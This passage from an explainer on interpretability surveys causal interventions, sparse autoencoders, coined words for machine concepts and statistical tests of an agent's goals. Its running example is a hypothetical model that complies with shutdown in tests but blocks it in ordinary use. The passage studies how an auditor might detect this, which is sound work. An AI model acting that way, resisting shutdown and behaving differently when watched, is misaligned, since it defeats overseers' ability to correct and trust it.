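Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids the theorem, and in Pythia the linear scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But every result then depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly, and some small networks don't. Arghal and colleagues' non-linear probe partly recovered a map of the grid that their linear probe largely missed, so a researcher limited to linear tools might have concluded that the map wasn't there. However, Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language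 model that has been shown to use a non-linearly stored variable, and the grid maps are not a clear counterexample, because the single-layer swaps had no effect.

Sutter and colleagues see no general way to resolve this choice. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are stored linearly, and otherwise a compromise between the map's accuracy and complexity. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for the task with names, but admit they cannot justify this formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so these maps too may have learned part of the answer.

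### Right answers by the wrong route

Tests that use linear maps can also mislead, because swapping activations may put a network into a state that no real input would produce. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions often do this, and the unusual state can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. The network may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how it usually works.

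Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' normal behaviour, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could also switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". For pathways that visibly changed the activity of individual neurons, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly from the planted pathways. The search learns whatever makes the swaps succeed, and the planted pathways were an easy way to do that.

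This shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how common it is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction that carried the real information. Their test was unreliable for pathways where each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

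### What makes a match explanatory

Geiger and colleagues respond to Sutter and colleagues' theorem by separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether saying so explains anything. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, networks implement a vast number of algorithms. Each match between a network and an algorithm gives researchers some real control, at least in principle, because they can use it to change the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts. But a match is a good explanation only if it also helps predict what the network will do in new cases.

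They illustrate this with a different circuit for the matching task. It checks whether the first pair matches and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so it never works out whether the second pair matches. A clever map can still recover that fact:

second pair matches = (first pair matches ↔ final answer is "yes").

This is the same method that defined "complocks" from "complies", with ↔ again meaning "both or neither". Under this map, the new circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm. But to imitate a change in "first pair matches" alone, a researcher has to rewire part of the circuit rather than just change a number.

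The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work at once for arrows, because the child only has to recognise whether they match. The same can't be assumed of a network that merely matches the algorithm under an elaborate map, because the map may not extend to arrows. Researchers usually also want to understand cases they haven't tested, and often want to know how a system will behave after more training.

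Geiger and colleagues explain convincingly why a complicated match can be worthless, but they do not say which maps will support good predictions. They expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. That was true of the algorithm that copied the first object, but the perfect scores on untrained language models suggest that flexible maps can be quite easy to find. The failure on new names is better support for Geiger and colleagues' view.

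Geiger and colleagues also discuss a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network exactly, but someone could still prefer the simpler one and call the exception an error, for instance because the wider system tends to correct it. There is the same choice in the useless key example, between "goes to the goal square, with some errors" and "goes to the goal square and is drawn to keys". If training on unrelated mazes made the detours disappear, it would be more reasonable to call them errors.

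### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found by intervention help predict a model's behavior. They mainly used Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. It was right 96% of the time when prices were in dollars and 91% when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

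Their best method starts from a causal model of how Llama solves the task and a linear map that locates the causal model's variables. For each new question, the researchers copy a variable's value from that question into several old questions that Llama answered correctly. If the answers change as the causal model predicts, Llama has probably processed the new question in the usual way, and its answer is likely to be right.

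The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An ordinary probe, trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, scored 0.96 on dollar prices but only 0.63 on lira prices. The causal method scored 0.91 and 0.86. It was the best in 8 of 10 tests with altered questions, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. So a property that a probe can read under familiar conditions may be of little use under new ones, while variables the model actually uses are more likely to remain informative.

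The method worked best on tasks that researchers already understood well. On a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to algebra, with questions in their usual form, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence alone. Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, but this relationship did not hold when accuracy was close to perfect. Some variables in early layers could be swapped almost without error but hardly predicted mistakes, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right.

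Other evidence suggests that a model can use several mechanisms for one task. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers identify as carrying out a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants, with both variants in a pair coming from the same task, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant, although this never happened for arithmetic. Blocking an order to pause and blocking an order to delete files could likewise depend on different parts of a model, even if an auditor records both as "resists shutdown".

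### Looking inside for complocking

Internal evidence can help when more behavioural tests of the same kind would not. In the earlier example, an auditor's 200 shutdown tests could not show whether a model complied in general or complocked, blocking every shutdown outside tests. The auditor could look for an internal variable that differs between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then copy its value from an ordinary-looking prompt into a shutdown test. If the model complocks and the auditor has found the right variable, the model should now block the shutdown.

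Suppose the auditor thinks the swap has a 30% chance of missing the variable that a complocking model relies on, and would certainly cause blocking if it hit the variable. If the model still complies after the swap, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of compliance by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Odds of 1,000 to 1 would become about 3,300 to 1. Repeating the same swap would add little evidence, because a swap that missed the variable once would probably miss it again. If the model blocked the order, that would be strong evidence for complocking, provided the swap had not activated an unusual pathway.

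Before any of this can happen, the auditor must suspect that tests matter, pick prompts to represent tests and ordinary use, propose a causal model, and decide which maps to allow and what score is good enough. The prompts may also differ in ways the auditor didn't intend. If the test prompts are all short and the ordinary ones are long, the variable labelled "test" may track length instead, and the auditor would find this out only by trying short ordinary prompts or long test prompts. Some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, search a model's activations for features without starting from an auditor's labels.

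## Do models use concepts that people have no words for?

A probe or a causal model can only test a description that somebody has already thought of. Two experiments suggest how much such tests may miss. In one, image classifiers relied on patterns that people cannot see. In the other, a chess program used ideas that some of the world's best players had to learn from examples.

### Patterns that people cannot see

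An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. For example, the network may classify a photograph as a cat when it still looks exactly like a dog to us. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations can add real evidence for "cat", in a form people don't notice. Many researchers had seen such errors as quirks of the network.

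They call any function f that turns an image x into a number a feature. Suppose the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. It is robust if this average stays above 0 even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, robust or not. A faint texture that predicts "cat" as well as whiskers do is just as good.

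To test this, the researchers picked a random class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the altered images looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

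In a stricter version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A person who learned the classes from these images would call every ordinary dog a cat. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so it had learned the invisible patterns even though the visible patterns also predicted its training labels.

Later papers disputed what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are entangled with things people do have words for, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of usefulness, based on whether a network can learn good general representations from these patterns alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features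 at all and only exploit blind spots in a particular network, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. None of these points invalidates the 43.7% result, because mere noise could not have taught a new network to recognise real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that we cannot expect explanations of a network to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as it relies on such features. That may be true of faint patterns in pixels, but people can learn some unfamiliar concepts.

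### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts behind its plans. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another because the preferred line shows more of the concept. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse one, then

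v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

A computer found the simplest v that met this condition, meaning the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so nobody had to name the concept first. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers tried to teach each resulting direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and this test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions were not clearly easier to build from AlphaZero's own games than from human games.

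Each of four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scores rose, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, so the players could have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style.

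The concepts were also less alien than the image patterns that people can't see. One concept involved improving your own pieces while restricting your opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players have words for all of this, but they rarely combine the ideas in that way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved putting space and active pieces ahead of material and king safety. A different grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept before studying the solutions, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

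Having "no words" for a pattern can mean that people cannot perceive it, or only that they have no short name for it. In the second case, observers can still describe the pattern at length, but they are unlikely to do so until something draws their attention to it.

### A dictionary built without labels

Researchers who want to find such patterns in language models often use sparse autoencoders. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions by rewriting each set of activations x as a sum:

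x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions d₁ to dₘ are the entries of the dictionary, and b is a constant. Each number f measures how active an entry is, and most of them are zero. In a common version, training minimises

(squared error of the sum) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where λ sets the penalty for using entries. In a dictionary with 49,152 entries for the small language model GPT-2, about 42 are active at a time.

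An autoencoder seems to avoid the problem of an imposed vocabulary because it learns only from the model's activations, without labels for colours, doors or shutdowns. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the model's true features.

But the penalty also favours some vocabularies over others. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with those six entries describes a blue square as 1 × blue + 1 × square, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, can use a single "blue square" entry of length 1. This entry needs an activity of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, so the lower penalty pushes training towards the nine compounds rather than the six features the network uses.

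Similarly, one dictionary for a language model might have an entry for shutdown orders and another for signs of a test, while a larger dictionary might have separate entries for shutdown orders inside and outside tests. Which entries the autoencoder learned would depend partly on the penalty and the dictionary's size, both of which the researchers choose.

### No single list of units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are atomic, meaning they cannot be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries each, and also used two dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

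One test for completeness, called "stitching", adds entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added entry makes the smaller dictionary's reconstruction more accurate, it supplies missing information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had a similar entry and now counts the same information twice. Many entries were new. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart among the smallest dictionary's 768 entries. The smallest dictionary also reconstructed activations less accurately when that phrase came up.

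To test whether the entries in the 49,152-entry dictionary were atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder to rebuild their directions from a smaller set of components. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system included a component for Californian cities. Given descriptions of an entry's components, GPT-4o-mini chose the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

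The components explained only about 55% of the variation in the larger dictionary's directions. The researchers also chose the number of components, so these were not the long-sought basic units. The stitching result is stronger evidence against a single correct dictionary. Enlarging a dictionary adds missing information but also combines features that a smaller one keeps separate, so no size avoids both problems.

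Repeating the training can also change the result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found dictionaries to be highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values. One of them is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If two equally accurate dictionaries for one model contain different entries, an entry's presence in either one doesn't prove that the model uses that unit.

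### How entries get their names

Saying what an entry stands for still requires human words. Entry 41,902 is only a direction and a record of when it was active, so researchers usually have a language model name it. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the texts on which an entry was most active and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the entry. Half of them did, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5. Descriptions of ordinary dictionaries' entries averaged about 0.90.

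A high score is evidence that the words predict when the entry is active, but the choice of test texts matters a lot. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine an entry that responds to two rare topics, Socrates and Los Angeles. If none of the test texts mentions either, the description "Socrates" gets a perfect score by predicting that the entry is never active. Including enough texts that activate the entry prevents this, but a yes-or-no test still doesn't measure how strongly the entry responds.

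Zhang and Wang therefore have the judging model rank three texts by how strongly they activate the entry. They compared this method with older ones on 80 artificial entries, each with a correct description and an incorrect one that swapped strong and moderate activation. Their method identified the correct description for all 80 entries, compared with 67 for a method that predicts activation on a fixed scale and at most 22 for yes-or-no methods.

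An entry may also miss texts that its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activated an entry, had it write ten similar ones, and checked how many of these also activated the entry. Among 1,347 entries with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate an entry to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Larger dictionaries tended to have less reliable entries.

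A low score is harder to interpret, because the entry may be meaningless or may track something real for which English has no good phrase. The invisible patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' images would probably get low scores for the second reason, although classifiers relied on them. Researchers who keep only the entries with good descriptions will therefore tend to find concepts that people already have, and may conclude that the model thinks as we do.

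### Random dictionaries that do almost as well

A dictionary with random parts should score much worse than a trained one if good scores show that the trained one has captured the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose features they knew, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the best found 43%.

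They then trained dictionaries on real language models while restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, its directions stayed exactly as random as they had been at the start. In a milder version, the directions could move, but only within a limited distance of their starting points. The researchers report these headline scores:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
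|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results for reproduction and fact-changing came from the milder restriction, which let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, leaving considerable room to learn. Completely fixed random directions did worse on both, reproducing only 58% of the variation. But in one comparison they detected known concepts as well as an ordinary dictionary did. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

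Korznikov and colleagues reasonably present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. The scores measure how well words fit an entry or how useful an entry is for a task, but they don't show that the model divides things up the same way.

Zhang and Wang's 2026 evaluation of more than 600 dictionaries also found that the judging model did worse on the most dominant entries, meaning those with the largest average share of the total activity. It ranked three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference is small, but the dominant entries account for most of what the dictionary represents. They were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

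Two such entries in a dictionary for the language model Pythia were active on different words, one mainly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose". But when the researchers added each entry's direction to the model's activations, the effects on its output were very similar. Labels based on when the entries were active would have made them look like different concepts.

### Coining words for machine concepts

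Familiar words can mislead, so one response is to invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare this to chess players coining "fork" and "pin" to avoid describing each pattern at length. A new word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from ours. If a neuron seems to track whether a review is positive, Hewitt and colleagues suggest calling the property "sentiment-M", with M for machine, until someone finds out how it differs from ordinary sentiment.

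Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even if a long description in existing words can express any new idea. Without the word "house", they point out, it would be tedious to talk about houses and impossible to form words such as "houseboat". They also doubt that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, because models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack.

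Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Words enter the model as lists of numbers called embeddings. The researchers train only the new word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

Two of the three experiments taught Google's Gemma new words for human concepts. One word made Gemma more likely to give answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word greatly increased that chance.

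Only the remaining experiment tried to communicate a concept from the machine to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely good-M" answers, Gemma wrote ones that it later scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" answers. Asked for an "extremely not good-M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma once refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave refusals. So the word captured something about how Gemma scores answers. A comparison with the ordinary word "good" would help to show whether it captured anything that English doesn't.

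In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked the model to describe each word and replaced the word in the prompt with its description. The descriptions moved the model 83% of the way on average, but only 32% for a word that made it say "like" more often.

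The model generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

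In this case, people already had the word, but it had come to affect the models in a way no English speaker would guess. Words in an auditor's instructions could also have unexpected effects, so a model's reaction to the word "shutdown" may not show how it would react to an actual shutdown. The experiments are weaker evidence that people can learn new concepts from machines, because the researchers chose the seven properties in advance.

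In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models could teach people such concepts through conversation. For example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill might introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", set suitable puzzles and answer the player's questions. They acknowledge that this relies on the model's cooperation, and that inspecting the model directly may be better for high-stakes uses if it could be deceptive.

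### Detecting that a concept is missing

Before coining a word, people need some sign that they lack one. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for cases in which an unnamed concept upsets the expected relation between two named ones. They illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller goes underground, both distances shrink, because they also depend on depth, for which the traveller has no concept.

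To find such cases in a network, the researchers train a model that must reach its answer through a list of human concepts, which gives a direction q for each. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations supplies unnamed directions d. A third model, free to use any information, shows how strongly each direction affects the answer. The researchers use this to calculate a similarity s between −1 and 1, which ignores differences that don't matter for the task. Two named concepts and an unnamed direction are "frustrated" if

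sign of s(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d).

For example, if s(q₁, q₂) is −0.5, s(q₁, d) is −0.6 and s(q₂, d) is −0.7, the product of the last two is +0.42. Its sign differs from that of s(q₁, q₂), so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.42.

The measure detected the difference between simulated flat and round worlds, while an ordinary measure of similarity did not. The researchers also tested the measure on two real tasks. For detecting sarcastic headlines, the named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. For telling gulls from terns in photographs, the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two named concepts fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the list.

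The researchers had picked the missing concepts because these were already known to have the right pattern of correlations. The statistical evidence was also borderline, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each task from ten training runs that shared much of their data. A high score is a sign that something may be missing, but researchers still have to work out what.

The larger limitation is that a concept can be missing without causing frustration. In the warehouse example, brightness, the charger and nearness to the door always occurred together, so all the signs would be positive and the frustration score would be 0, even though the robot was following the light. The method works best when a hidden variable moves known ones in unexpected directions. It would miss a hidden variable that had always agreed with the known ones, which is the most dangerous case for someone inferring a goal.

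### Useful without being unique

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a dictionary doesn't need to be the only correct one to be useful. Leask and colleagues themselves recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

This is a good reply when the task is to come up with hypotheses. Suppose a dictionary for the warehouse robot's network had an entry that was active whenever the camera faced the lit tile. A researcher who had never thought about light might look at the images that activated the entry and decide to move the lamp. If the robot followed the lamp, that would be good evidence about the robot, even if another training run would have produced a different dictionary or the entry had started as a random direction.

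The reply is much weaker when someone uses a dictionary to conclude that a model lacks a concept. A small dictionary can leave out a feature, and a large one can divide it among several entries. Even a well-named entry may fail to activate on some examples of its concept. If an entry called "harmful requests" stays inactive while a model reads a message, the message may be harmless or may be a kind of harmful request that the entry misses.

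## How can an auditor test whether a vocabulary fits an agent?

The warehouse robot's observers would be lucky if a dictionary entry drew their attention to the lamp. Auditors usually can't count on that, so they need tests that can show their vocabulary fits an agent badly before anyone has thought of a better one. The simplest test is to move a few objects around a warehouse, and the most expensive is to train dozens of models whose goals the researchers already know.

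### Separating cases

The observers first rearrange the warehouse so that each of their three predicates applies to a different tile. One tile has the charger, another has the yellow paint, a third is nearest the door, and the fourth has none of these. In 20 new runs, the robot stops at the yellow tile 11 times, at the charger 4 times, at the tile nearest the door 3 times and at the fourth tile twice.

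In 20 runs, a robot that picked tiles at random would stop at each one about 5 times, and it would reach the yellow tile 11 or more times in only about 0.4% of such experiments. The observers can therefore rule out the charger and the door as the goals of a reliable robot. "Goes to yellow" fits better, but it is wrong in 9 of the 20 runs.

The number of separating cases an auditor needs depends on how many things the agent can do. With four tiles, a single arrangement can separate up to four hypotheses. If a language model can only comply or refuse, each case splits the hypotheses into at most two groups, so the auditor needs at least three cases to separate eight hypotheses.

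The result can mislead if the observers leave the yellow paint and the charger on the same tiles for all 20 runs, because the robot may favour the painted tile for another reason, such as a smoother floor. Moving both to random tiles before each run would reduce this risk. An agent may also behave differently just because a situation is unusual, as a language model may when it recognises a test.

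### Measuring how well a goal fits

A robot that likes yellow but often slips could stop at the yellow tile 11 times out of 20, and so could a robot that follows something nobody has recorded. The noisy-choice model has a parameter, β, that measures how closely an agent's choices follow a proposed goal. If the marked tile is worth 1 to the robot and the other three are worth 0, then

P(marked tile) = e^β / (e^β + 3).

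β is 0 at chance level, which is 5 stops out of 20. The 11 stops at yellow give a β of about 1.3, although with so few runs any value from about 0.3 to 2.3 is plausible. For the charger and the door, β is slightly below 0. A robot that reached its goal 19 times out of 20 would have a β of about 4. If the robot sought yellow that reliably, the observers' record would be about 11,000 times less likely than if it chose at random.

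None of the three hypotheses fits well. One observer watches the film of the runs again and suggests adding "is best lit" to the vocabulary. The robot stopped at the best-lit tile in all 20 runs. The best-fitting β for this goal is infinite, and values below about 2.9 are hard to reconcile with the record.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed this use of β for robots that learn what a person wants. Here the robot is the observer and the person is the agent. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, so a robot could work out which of its hypotheses was best but not whether any of them was good. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate the goal and β together:

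new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(what the person did | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and θ is a set of weights on the features the person might care about. If every set of weights fits best with a low β, the robot can stop and ask what the person means.

To test this, the researchers had twelve people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it spread probability over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

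The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

A clumsy agent can also produce a low β. In another scenario, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. According to the robot's formula, the best path went straight down and then stayed just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, even though the robot had the right feature. The robot identified the correct weights once it had all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

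They also studied people who pushed the robot while it was moving, building on *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). Here the robot estimates β from wasted effort. If someone pushes it mostly sideways and the cup ends up slightly closer to the table, a direct downward push would have done the same with less effort, so the person probably wanted something else. The 2020 study compared a robot that estimated β with one that learned from every push. The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement when people were correcting something it had no feature for, but there was no significant difference when it had the right feature.

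Bobu and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that a rich set of hypotheses can make a bad fit look like slight noise. If the robot can choose from hundreds of goals, one of them will usually explain any single demonstration fairly well. An auditor who can describe a language model as helpful, cautious, lazy, confused or eager to please has the same problem. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more data, and more varied data, so that one wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain everything.

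### Predicting new cases

The observer proposed "is best lit" after watching the runs that the phrase was supposed to explain, so the observers test it on 40 new runs. Before each run, they move the charger, the paint and the lamp to random tiles. The robot stops at the best-lit tile 38 times and at the yellow tile 10 times. Ten stops at the yellow tile is what one would expect if yellow made no difference.

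The observers then measure how surprising the new runs are under each hypothesis. If a hypothesis gave probability p to the tile where the robot stopped, the surprise for that run is −log₂ p bits. Random choice gives every tile a probability of ¼, so the surprise is 2 bits per run. The "yellow" hypothesis gives the yellow tile its earlier share of 55%, and the "best lit" hypothesis, with a β of 4, gives the best-lit tile about 95%. The observers also add a penalty for complexity to each of these two hypotheses.

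| Hypothesis | Cost of the 40 new runs | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80 bits | 0 bits | 80 bits |
| Goes to yellow, 55% of the time | 91 bits | 10 bits | 101 bits |
| Goes to the best-lit tile, 95% of the time | 15 bits | 10 bits | 25 bits |

"Goes to yellow" now predicts worse than random choice. A hypothesis that listed the robot's first 20 stops would have fitted them perfectly but predicted none of the new runs.

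Testing on new cases already penalises hypotheses that fit only the old ones. The extra penalty accounts for the number of hypotheses the observers have tried. If they tried 1,000 predicates that had nothing to do with the robot, about four would match 11 or more of 20 runs by luck. Specifying one predicate out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a penalty of that size roughly cancels the advantage of trying so many. In the first 20 runs of the new arrangement, "goes to yellow" saved only 6 bits compared with random choice, so it would have failed even then with this penalty.

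Statisticians disagree about how much to penalize a model for complexity. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares three common rules on data about how people choose between gambles. AIC's penalty is 1 unit for each adjustable number in a model, and BIC's is about 2 units each when there are 50 observations. The penalty under the third rule, minimum description length, was substantially larger and could differ between two models with equally many adjustable numbers. This rule selected the simplest model of probability weighting for more people than the other rules did. All three rules, though, selected a model with probability weighting for most people. An auditor can similarly check whether a conclusion holds under different penalties. For example, "best lit" would still beat random choice if the penalty were 60 bits.

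The penalties also depend on the language the auditor uses to state the hypotheses, as with "complies" and "complocks", so the auditor should set the penalties before seeing the results.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used prediction to test auditing tools. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote a rule, and used it to predict the model's other decisions. The researchers also checked whether the auditor's rule mentioned the same facts as the hidden rule.

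When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the best internal tools, which traced how much each fact affected the decision, improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, perhaps because their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which decided the answer. The input named all the relevant facts, so the auditors had to choose the right words but not find new ones.

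New cases also help little if they resemble the old ones too closely, as further runs in the original warehouse would. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment may help distinguish real goals from spurious ones. A real goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one may not.

### Patterns in the errors

The observers could have found the lamp sooner by studying the nine runs in which the robot did not go to yellow. It went to the charger in four, the tile nearest the door in three and the unmarked tile in two. Random errors would send it to each about three times, so these counts give no reason to suspect a missing variable.

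But suppose the robot went to yellow in all of the first 11 runs and in none of the last nine. If the misses had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the chance of all nine coming at the end would be about 1 in 168,000. Something must have changed after the eleventh run. The film shows that the lamp hung over the yellow tile for the first 11 runs, and that a worker then began moving it around. The figure of 0.4% made yellow look so convincing because it was calculated as if all 20 choices were independent, even though the lamp had stayed in the same place for the first 11.

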